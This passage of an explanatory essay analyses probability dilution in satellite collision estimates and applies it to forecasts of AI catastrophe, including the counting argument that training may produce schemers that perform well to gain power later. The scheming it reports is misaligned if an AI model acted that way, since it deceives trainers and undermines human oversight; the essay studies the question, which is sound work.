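A consistent Bayesian does not expect worse data to lower the probability of a collision. Averaged over all the data that might arrive, the posterior equals the prior:

average of P(collision given data) = P(collision).

An analyst who expects new data to lower the probability on average should already have lowered it. The table applies this to the million passes, where S is the position uncertainty.

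| Tracking | Average P, all passes | Average P, real collisions | Passes with P above 1 in 10,000 | Collisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| S = 100 m | 1 in a million | 0.25% | 780 | 98% |
| S = 500 m | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 3,500 | 50% |
| S = 1,000 m | 1 in a million | 0.0025% | 0 | 0% |
| No information | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0 | 0% |

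As tracking gets worse, the estimated probability of collision falls sharply for the one pass in a million that ends in a collision and rises very slightly, on average, for the other 999,999. The average across all the passes stays the same.

The dilution curve gives a different impression because it keeps the estimated miss distance fixed, at 25 metres in the earlier example, while S grows. In practice, larger errors also scatter the estimates more widely. With S at 800 metres, the estimated miss distance would be 25 metres or less only about once in 2,000 attempts, even for two satellites heading for a direct hit.

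Poor data is still harmful. When S rises from 100 to 500 metres, the operator has to move satellites more than four times as often and catches only half as many collisions.

### How far the flat prior is to blame

The standard calculation assumes a flat prior, which is correct in this example out to 10 kilometres, so the standard formula is accurate when S is much smaller than that. An operator with the correct prior would therefore still see dilution and miss every collision when S was 1,000 metres.

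The flat prior causes an error when S is very large. Once S exceeds about 7 kilometres, the standard formula cannot give a probability as high as one in a million, whatever the data. When S is 100 kilometres, the highest probability it can give is five in a billion, which is 200 times too low.

A more serious problem arises if real crossing points cluster near the centre. If collisions were ten times as common as an even spread implies, a computed probability of 1 in 50,000 should be about 1 in 5,000, which exceeds NASA's threshold for a manoeuvre.

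Ignorance alone does not justify an even spread of probability. Morris and colleagues point out that several priors could be called uninformative, and each gives a different collision probability. For example, if an analyst treated every miss distance up to 10 kilometres as equally likely, instead of every point on the disc, the prior probability of a collision would be one in a thousand.

The Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar complaint in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), writing that probabilities derived from noninformative priors "tend to be too strong". He accepts that they are valid if the assumed prior is valid, but thinks they typically make no sense as unconditional statements.

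### The value of further information

An operator can be right to leave a satellite where it is and still have good reason to want more data. Suppose a manoeuvre costs 1 unit and always prevents a collision, while a collision costs 5,000 units and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Doing nothing costs 0.5 units on average, less than a manoeuvre. With perfect tracking, the operator would manoeuvre only in the 1 case in 10,000 that required it, and the average cost would drop to 0.0001 units. Perfect tracking is therefore worth about half the cost of a manoeuvre.

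Imperfect tracking can be worth almost as much as perfect tracking. If it caught 90% of collisions and gave a false alarm on 1% of misses, its value would be about 0.44. But no amount of tracking beforehand would help if the same probability described the tumbling satellite, because its path depends on thruster pushes that have not happened yet.

People who run collision assessments draw a similar distinction. Hejduk and Snow, in *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*, say that a low probability does not establish that a satellite is safe, but that leaving it alone is "not an inherently unsafe posture". Like NASA's handbook, they compare badly tracked objects to untracked ones.

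*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) describes a simulated population of 300,000 objects in low orbit big enough to disable a satellite. Only about 25,000 of these correspond to currently tracked objects. Hejduk and Snow think it would be inconsistent to accept the risk from the rest but demand large manoeuvres whenever a tracked object's data are poor. They also ask how anyone could know that such a manoeuvre would make the satellite safer. If the data were pure noise, it would not, because the probability of a collision would be one in a million both before and after the move.

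This is a good argument against moving the satellite, but a weaker one against worrying about it. An operator can request more observations of known debris, but not of debris that nobody has found.

The number of encounters that need this attention may be manageable. Hejduk and Snow counted events for 12 spacecraft at altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometres between October 2018 and December 2023. When decisions were made one day ahead, the collision probability exceeded the threshold of 1 in 10,000 about 1.1 times per spacecraft per year. In about 1.1 more events, it was below the threshold but would have exceeded it at the peak of the dilution curve. Another 30 or so events were substantially diluted, but even their peak probability was too low to change the decision. By contrast, a rule requiring a manoeuvre whenever a collision lay within three standard deviations of the estimate would have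 been triggered 78 times.

One existing test, described in Hejduk and Snow's earlier paper, compares the likelihood of a collision in the current encounter with the usual risk between the same two objects. A high ratio triggers an alarm, a low ratio dismisses the encounter, and anything in between means the operator should wait for more data. If the case is still unresolved when time runs out, the operator must decide anyway. NASA's default was to manoeuvre if practicable for encounters among the four satellites of its Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, and not to manoeuvre for encounters between those satellites and other catalogued objects.

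### The dispute over the theorem

People disagree about whether false confidence is a fault at all. Users of the online forum LessWrong debated the question under *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, an essay by viking_math. The essay argues that uncertainty is not evidence, and that treating it as evidence can produce errors of any size.

Several readers replied that the satellite example contained no paradox. One wrote that someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still safely predict that they will not win. The same reader imagined a man forced to play Russian roulette while his wife, who has seen where the live round is, watches silently. She knows whether he should spin the cylinder again, but he does not. If one of the six chambers is loaded, the risk for him is one in six whether or not he spins. He is in the operator's position, and his wife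 is in that of a statistician who fixes the truth before testing a method.

That reader also denied that a failing sensor would make an operator more confident of safety. On a collision course, the operator would get "more scared more slowly". This is right if the operator keeps the earlier, better data, because new noisy measurements don't erase it. An operator who had only the noisy measurements would start from a much lower probability of collision.

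Another reader argued that if tracking is accurate only to 100 metres, an operator who wants to prevent collisions has to avoid every approach within about that distance. Most of the manoeuvres would be unnecessary and a few might cause collisions, which the reader described as a consequence of poor data. Someone objected that keeping satellites 100 metres apart also keeps them 10 metres apart. The reader agreed but called it very wasteful.

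A defender of the essay imagined a control room in which good tracking data gives a 70% chance that two satellites are safe. A colleague insists on 99.9%, because satellites hardly ever collide, and is fired. A Bayesian would agree with using the 70%, since it already accounts for both the rarity of collisions and the tracking data. The defender's point was that someone who heard only "99.9%" would assume it came from precise measurements. The defender concluded that people should be careful, which does not require abandoning ordinary probability.

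viking_math answered that the satellite example was deliberately obvious and that the same mistake is harder to spot elsewhere. The essay's other examples include an analysis of the origins of Covid-19 by the group Rootclaim. Rootclaim guessed that there was a 10% chance that laboratory researchers would have inserted a particular genetic sequence in the way observed. viking_math objected that the real frequency could be one in a thousand, which would make the resulting evidence wrong by a factor of 100. The readers' defence of the satellite probability does not cover this case. They could appeal to the known rarity of collisions, whereas Rootclaim had no record of how often researchers make such insertions that way.

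Statisticians were arguing about the underlying issue long before the theorem appeared. Christian Robert (2011), in *Discussion of “Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?”*, wrote that Bayesian and frequentist regions usually contain the truth about equally often. Balch and colleagues accept that the two kinds of estimate usually converge with moderate amounts of data, but argue that the theorem reopens the dispute because it applies even where they have converged. However, as the parcel example showed, more data confine the problem to smaller intervals.

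Cunen and colleagues agree that the standard Bayesian calculation is misleading here, and describe it as biased in repeated use. In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) also say that the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased, although the miss distance can be inferred accurately. Cunen and colleagues add that experienced assessors already know about the bias, and use the probability to pick out dangerous encounters without treating a low value as a guarantee of safety.

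Their worked example shows what "biased" means in practice. The combined radius is 2, the true miss distance is 1.99, the estimated distance is 5 and the standard deviation of the error is 2.5. Their frequentist method gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard Bayesian calculation gives about 5%. The Bayesian 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, so it narrowly excludes the true distance.

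The 22% is the share of data sets that would give an estimated distance of 5 or more if two satellites were only just going to collide, not the share of such encounters that end in a collision. If true crossing points were spread evenly, about 5% of encounters with these data would end in a collision, so the Bayesian figure would be the right one for comparing costs. The frequentist figure is useful for controlling how often the method misleads an operator whose satellites are about to collide.

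Martin and colleagues answer the natural objection that false confidence appears only when somebody already knows the truth. They say that a simulation needs a known true value, but a claim in a real application is true or false whether or not anyone knows which. This is correct, but it does not establish how often the operator will meet each kind of case, and the Bayesian's average depends on that frequency. Balch and colleagues concede that their work does not refute an old Bayesian criticism of frequentism, that a method can have good error rates and still give plainly counterintuitive answers.

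### A prior that matches real frequencies

The Bayesian defence works in the example because one in a million is the real frequency of collisions. Balch and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, saying that a posterior based on an aleatory prior is arguably aleatory itself.

Morris and colleagues doubt that the flat prior meets this condition. They accept it as a reasonable expression of ignorance, but some crossing points may be more frequent than others even when we have no reason to favour any of them. They combined the collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 and got a total of about 1.2%. The prior must match real frequencies for this to mean that about 12 in every 1,000 such telescopes would be hit over the same period.

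Morris and colleagues compared similar totals for two other satellites with estimates from a flux model, which treats debris somewhat like gas molecules and estimates how often it will strike. The two methods roughly agreed for the weather satellite NOAA 20. For ICESat-2, an Earth-observing satellite, the total from individual encounters was much higher than the flux model's figure. They had expected any error from the flat prior to make the total too low, because that prior gives collisions almost no weight. At least one of the methods must be inaccurate for ICESat-2, but the comparison doesn't show which.

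An alternative is to estimate the prior from past encounters. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) proposes a gamma distribution for the miss distance. This flexible curve gives more weight to near misses than the flat prior does. According to Morris and colleagues, its authors chose it mainly because it simplifies the calculations, and they had trouble fitting it. When Morris and colleagues tried the method on Hubble's records, the fit was so poor that they suspected they had made a mistake.

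Even with a good fit, the estimated frequency of misses below 10 metres depends heavily on which curve the analyst chose, because most recorded encounters have large estimated miss distances. Collisions are also too rare to check the estimate quickly. Suppose the real rate is one in 100,000 passes and an operator with useless tracking reports one in a million. That estimate is ten times too low, but the operator would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no collision in the first 10,000 passes. Satellite operators can keep counting passes, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable series of cases to count.

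## How ignorance can lower an estimate of AI catastrophe

With no past cases to count, a forecaster might reach a low probability of AI catastrophe in the same way that an operator with poor tracking reaches a low probability of collision. The argument would have three premises:

1. Catastrophe takes up a small part of the range of possible futures.
2. Someone who knows little about the future should spread probability over the whole range, which leaves little for catastrophe.
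3. The low probability that results is a reason to feel safe.

The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this argument in an essay that The Free Press published as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, and that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He did not give a numerical probability. He also wrote that because destruction is so easy to describe, people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic.

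Astral Codex Ten's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* considers several readings of Cowen's essay. In one, humanity dies in only one of 100 possible futures, so the risk is 1%. The post applies the same reasoning to an alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists 99 harmless cases and one in which the aliens kill everyone, this reasoning puts the risk at 1%. Listing another 100 harmless cases would halve that estimate.

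The reasoning about the starship has clearly gone wrong, but the same kind of reasoning gave a defensible answer for poorly tracked satellites. The satellite calculation used a combined radius R, an estimated miss distance D and a position uncertainty S, so it helps to ask what corresponds to each of these for AI.

### Looking for R, D and S

Engineers can measure R in metres, and geometry determines how much of the plane the collision disc covers, but nobody can measure possible futures this way. "Humanity dies" can be one item in a list of two or 200, and listing outcomes together doesn't make them equally likely. Astral Codex Ten adds that they may not be equally specific either. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than a story about aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread.

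Catastrophe may not be a small share of the possible outcomes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out an argument with six premises, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to follow. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this framing may bias estimates downwards, because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If such states are rare, spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes would make AI look more dangerous.

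For AI, the equivalent of D would be a prediction of how far from catastrophe the world will end up, on a scale that includes catastrophe. Lohn writes that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risk from AI. Forecasters therefore have no equivalent of a predicted miss of 25 metres.

S is the typical error of a prediction, which engineers can estimate from their instruments' past performance. The closest equivalent for AI is the spread of experts' answers, but that measures disagreement rather than error. Kauk's 241 language models agreed closely, but their agreement is little evidence of how wrong they might be.

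Narrower questions about AI do sometimes have a scale and a margin. Suppose engineers will have secured a country's power grid by 2046, and a forecaster expects AI capable of destroying it to appear in 2050, which leaves a margin of four years. If the forecast has a standard deviation of two years, the chance that the AI arrives first is 2.3%. With a standard deviation of eight years, it is 31%. As with the lorry on the bridge, the danger zone has a single cut-off, so a less precise forecast makes the grid look less safe.

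Ignorance doesn't always lead a forecaster to give catastrophe a very low probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the probability that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought these two scenarios equally likely and the only ones possible, would put the risk at 6%. Finding out which scenario was true would change that estimate to 2% or 10%.

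Some organisations have said how low an estimate of the risk would have to be to change their plans. The Future Fund, a charitable fund, held a contest in 2022 for essays on the future of AI. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, is invented. According to one entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to cause a major change of direction. The 3% figure is a threshold, like the satellite operator's 1 in 10,000, so it matters how an estimate gets below it.

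### Multiplying guesses

Ignorance can most easily lower an estimate of AI catastrophe when a forecaster divides the future into steps, guesses a probability for each and multiplies. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive, which they treat as layers of safety:

| Layer | How humanity survives |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful |
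| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make it so |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity |

Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, and the period is a few thousand years. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each layer in turn, the probability of destruction is

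P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare four layers of protection against AI catastrophe to four coin tosses, with humanity destroyed only if all four land tails. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90% and rises to about 66% if each is 10%. They think the 90% figures are too optimistic and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

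Multiplying the four 50% figures gives 6.25% whether they come from excellent evidence or from none. If they come from ignorance, the 6.25% reflects ignorance too, like the starship's 1%. Four coins can land in 16 equally likely ways, and one of them, all tails, is a catastrophe. Adding a fifth coin would lower the risk to one in 32. But the tossing stops at the first head, so the four-coin game can end in only five ways. Someone who treated those five endings as equally likely would put the risk at 20%.

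In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that breaking an outcome into stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make it look too improbable. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

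Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't adjust the probability of a later stage enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can bring the overall probability close to zero. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages and that he knew of no other likely route. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

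Kaufman has a point, since the multiplication is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and one surprising nomination cannot show how often the method fails. A long list also doesn't have to give a small number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, an essay from 2026, considers 11 claims, any one of which would save humanity if true, and still gets a 42% chance of doom. If the claims were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the result would have been 0.05%. The author then averaged the 42% with a much lower estimate from skilled forecasters, giving theirs 60% of the weight, to get the figure in the title. The previous year's figure was 3.38%, and the author attributes most of the rise to a change of method.

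Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps lowers the estimate for any outcome that requires every step to hold. In the models above that outcome is catastrophe, but in a safety case it can be safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) multiplied the confidence in the parts of an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and got only 0.2 for one of the argument's claims. Listing separate routes to disaster can instead inflate the estimate of catastrophe, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Ten independent routes with a 10% probability each add up to a 65% chance of disaster.

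### Survival stories that nobody has listed

The four layers may not be the only ways to survive. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) considers a forecaster who adds a catch-all layer for any others. With no idea whether this layer would work, the forecaster might give it a 50% chance, which halves the estimated risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. Suppose the forecaster then finds that the catch-all contains four equally possible survival stories and, knowing nothing about them either, gives each a 50% chance. The estimated risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%.

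The estimate has fallen by a factor of 16, even though the forecaster has learned only that they are ignorant about four more things. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range. Since the risk depends on the catch-all, he thinks we probably can't give an unconditional number for the risk either.

The second fall, from 3.125% to 0.39%, partly reflects an inconsistency. A forecaster's 50% chance that the catch-all fails already covers every story inside it. Dividing the catch-all into four stories without learning anything new should not change that 50%. Each story would then need an 84% chance of failing, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5, and the risk would remain 3.125%. If the forecaster had discovered four independent ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, that new knowledge would justify a lower estimate.

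The first fall in the estimate is harder to dismiss. The four-layer model counts any unlisted survival story as destruction, so leaving out a catch-all for such stories makes the estimate of destruction too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist. Carlsmith's model counts any unlisted route to catastrophe as survival, so leaving out a catch-all there makes the estimate of catastrophe too low.

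Grossi also shows that thinking harder about the layers can raise the estimate. People may need AI to oversee powerful AI, and an AI overseer would be reliable only if alignment had succeeded. He supposes that half of oversight's 50% chance of working comes from AI overseers. If alignment has failed, they fail too, so oversight has only a 25% chance of working and the risk is 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.375%. This is 50% higher than 6.25%, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly 33%.

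Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a successful ban on research, which also cannot help once the earlier layers have failed. If the three kinds are equally likely, oversight's chance of working falls to a third of 50%, or about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%. The exact figures are debatable, because he also assumes that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight. With a 50% chance of alignment, this would account for oversight's entire 50%, leaving nothing for the other methods and a risk of 12.5%. But he is right that the risk rises, because layers that tend to fail together offer less protection than the same number of independent ones.

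In all these calculations, the forecaster does not know whether any layer will work. The estimate ranges from 0.39% to 12.5% depending on how the forecaster divides the layers and whether they can fail together.

### Averaging uncertain risks

The contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reaches a low estimate without adding any steps. It adapts Carlsmith's model and uses a survey of 42 people recruited from online communities interested in AI risk. The survey asked for the probability of each of six steps leading from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

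The author then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. This procedure comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no signs of alien life. Low answers affect the result more than high ones. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give about 1%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

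The essay's headline figure for the risk, about 1.6%, is the geometric mean of 5,000 forecasts. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The forecasts' ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, was about 9.65%.

The arithmetic and geometric means can be far apart. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The arithmetic mean is 10%, but the geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.199), or 1.4%. The essay takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 1.6% in this example too. In the table, the two possible risks move further apart while their arithmetic mean stays at 10%.

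| Two equally likely risks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% and 15% | 10% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 1% and 19% | 10% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% and 19.9% | 10% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% and 19.999% | 10% | 0.14% | 0.16% |

In the geometric columns, as in the satellite table, the headline estimate falls towards zero as uncertainty grows, but the danger stays the same. If half of 1,000 planets faced a 0.1% risk and half faced a 19.9% risk, about 100 would suffer a catastrophe. The risks in every other row would also produce about 100. Insurance premiums based on the 1.4% estimate would cover only about a seventh of the losses.

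Readers of the essay raised this objection in several ways. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated forecasts put the risk above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which exceeds the headline estimate. Another imagined a fair coin that decides whether a second coin will land heads 99% or 1% of the time. The second coin has a 50% chance of heads, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

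A third reader noted that averaging the odds, as the essay does, avoids this last problem. It does give 50% for the coin, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't help with 0.1% and 19.9%. On the broader objection, the author said that either mean was defensible, weakly preferred the geometric one, and insisted that the distribution of risks mattered more than any summary of it.

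The paper illustrates this with a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance and all others 1%. The owner should sell the house or replace the wiring if Smith did the work, and need do almost nothing if someone else did, so it is worth finding out who wired it. This is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, and it is also why the man with the new hull sent out one empty ship. However, it does not justify the 1.6%, because the chance of a fire is still 10% until the owner finds out.

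Geometric means are easier to justify for combining several people's opinions. One reader suggested using them for that, then taking an arithmetic mean over any remaining uncertainty. The essay's numbers came from the opinions of 42 people, but the essay presents its 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in, and the overall probability across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean.

The random mixing did not by itself lower the simulated mean of 9.65%. When draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, and multiplying the survey's six arithmetic means gives almost the same figure, 9.74%. The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher because it used geometric means of odds for the individual steps. Part of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the order of averaging and multiplying.

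Mixing different respondents' answers matters if the same people tend to give low answers throughout. When the author kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean was 17.3% and the geometric mean was 2.3%. The author acknowledged that correlated answers were a weakness but thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

The headline figure also depends on a few very low answers. When the author removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The author had already replaced each zero with 1%, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

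The author did not treat 1.6% as safe, and compared it to telling a bone marrow donor that they have a 1.6% chance of dying, which would make anyone think hard. But 1.6% is below the fund's 3% threshold, while the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is more than three times that threshold.

### Which of these effects are dilution

*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) distinguishes false confidence from probability dilution, which comes from growing measurement error. None of these AI estimates shows dilution in this strict sense, because none starts with a measurement whose error could grow.

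The starship argument comes closest to the satellite case. It resembles the far end of the satellite curve, where tracking data are useless and only the prior is left. A satellite operator can still compare that prior with the number of satellites that have collided, but a forecaster who spreads probability over a list of futures has only the list. The forecaster's low estimate therefore reflects how they wrote the list.

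Grossi's unknown layers lower the estimate because the forecaster keeps making new 50% guesses, which no satellite calculation does. The geometric mean in the contest essay produces the curve most like that of satellite dilution, but for a different reason. When tracking gets worse, the operator's degree of belief in a collision falls. In the essay, the forecasts imply a risk of nearly 10% throughout, and only the geometric mean used to summarize them is lower. Better data would fix dilution, but reporting the arithmetic mean would be enough to fix the essay's summary.

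An estimate can mislead even without dilution. A forecaster who answered "1%" regardless of the evidence would show no dilution, because the estimate would never fall as the evidence got worse. But the forecaster would show extreme false confidence, because they would be 99% confident of safety even when a catastrophe was coming.

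## How starting assumptions push the estimate down or up

The less evidence a forecaster has, the more the estimate depends on the starting assumption. A common one is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. It works well for a raffle with 1,000 tickets, but for AI the answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Dividing the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, while dividing it into catastrophe and nine other outcomes gives 10%.

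Evidence can shrink this difference. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and 10%, and both then see a test result that is 20 times as likely if AI is safe as if a catastrophe is coming. Their estimates drop to 4.8% and 0.6%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to about four. Without such a result, they stay at 50% and 10%, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Careful mathematicians run into the same problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer is one third if the line joins two random points on the circle, one half if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and one quarter if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method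 treats different possibilities as equally likely, so nobody can say which answer is right without knowing the method. Satellite analysts face this problem when they choose a prior for the miss distance.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

Ignorance made danger look unlikely in the starship argument, but the principle of indifference can just as easily make it look almost certain. Suppose a powerful AI could end up with any of 1,000 goals, and humanity would survive only ten of them. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of disaster is 99%.

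Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument of this kind about scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that it earns a higher score, or reward. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A scheming AI can have almost any long-term goal and still earn a high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals.
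3. So there are more possible schemers with high rewards than possible non-schemers with high rewards.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

If the trainers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to care about the coins, about something that nearly always comes with them, or about the reward itself. A schemer might want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. It would collect the coins anyway, because a poor score might lead training to change its goals. The second premise could fail here because, as Carlsmith points out, training might keep changing the AI's goals however well it performs. Scheming would then achieve little.

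Carlsmith doesn't rely on the last step as it stands, and explains why with an example about where a man called Bob went to eat. If the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others, counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob went to a Chinese one, while counting cuisines gives 50%. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes has no clear reason to count restaurants rather than cuisines. Similarly, training might favour one whole class of AI over another, however many members each class has.

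Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and has gone through ordinary training.

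That figure takes account of reasons why training might avoid schemers. Engineers can build working cars even though most arrangements of car parts don't work, because they select very strongly for the rare ones that do. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks training may select against scheming because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. In a rough calculation, he supposes that a network takes up to 10,000 steps to process an input and that a schemer spends at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computation, working out that it should perform well. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He doubts that the calculation applies neatly to real systems.

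### The case against counting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the same reasoning to a question whose answer we already know. A network can either learn the pattern behind its training examples or memorise them and do anything on new ones. There are far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so by the counting argument, training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

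In one example, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of ways to get those 992 right while answering the rest arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. In practice, networks trained this way also get new sums right. In separate work, researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, even though the numbers inside them were often close to those of good networks.

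Belrose and Pope argue that high estimates of AI scheming come from misusing the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability. The principle works for dice, they say, because people make dice to land on each side equally often. But anyone can also use it to give any event a 50% chance by saying that it either happens or it doesn't. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

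Readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the two had counted the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn simple patterns such as addition. The readers who defended counting added that safe goals would still be rare, because the simplest goals that fit the training are probably not the ones people want.

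Another reader asked what counting the possibilities still added to the argument once some counted for much more than others. This reader cited an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to go for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin, although many strange goals would also have fitted those rounds. One of the defenders answered that this AI was far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how an AI that could scheme would behave.

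The addition example defeats the strict argument because it shows that a large count can go with a negligible probability, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%. Someone who stops counting goals has one less reason to expect scheming, but still needs a reason to rule it out. Before anyone had trained large networks, many researchers expected them to memorise. It was reasonable to give that outcome a serious probability, even though the expectation turned out to be wrong.

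To get as low as 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need evidence about what training favours, and they briefly offer some. For instance, they note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Such evidence is worth more than either side's counting, but a few short observations are a weak basis for 99.9% confidence.

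The same dispute continued in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, where one reader argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless somebody built friendliness into the division. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that most DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to design training that produces AI with no wish to kill us as reliably as evolution produces legs. The author accepted that counting is some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the less the count resembles real training. This seems right, and it means Carlsmith's hazy argument can still be a reason to investigate, though it is a weak basis for any particular number.

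### The theorem favours neither side

The false confidence theorem could be used equally against low and high estimates of AI catastrophe, because the error it describes affects whichever small region contains the truth. In the satellite case, that region is a collision.

Two equally ignorant forecasters can reach opposite conclusions by spreading probability evenly over different sets of possibilities. One who spreads it over 1,000 possible futures, ten of them catastrophic, will be 99% sure of safety even if a catastrophe is coming. Another who spreads it over 1,000 possible goals for an AI, ten of them safe, will be 99% sure of danger even if the AI is going to be harmless. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that low estimates are too low must first show that catastrophes are a small share of the possibilities, which people disagree about.

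### What the forecasters assumed

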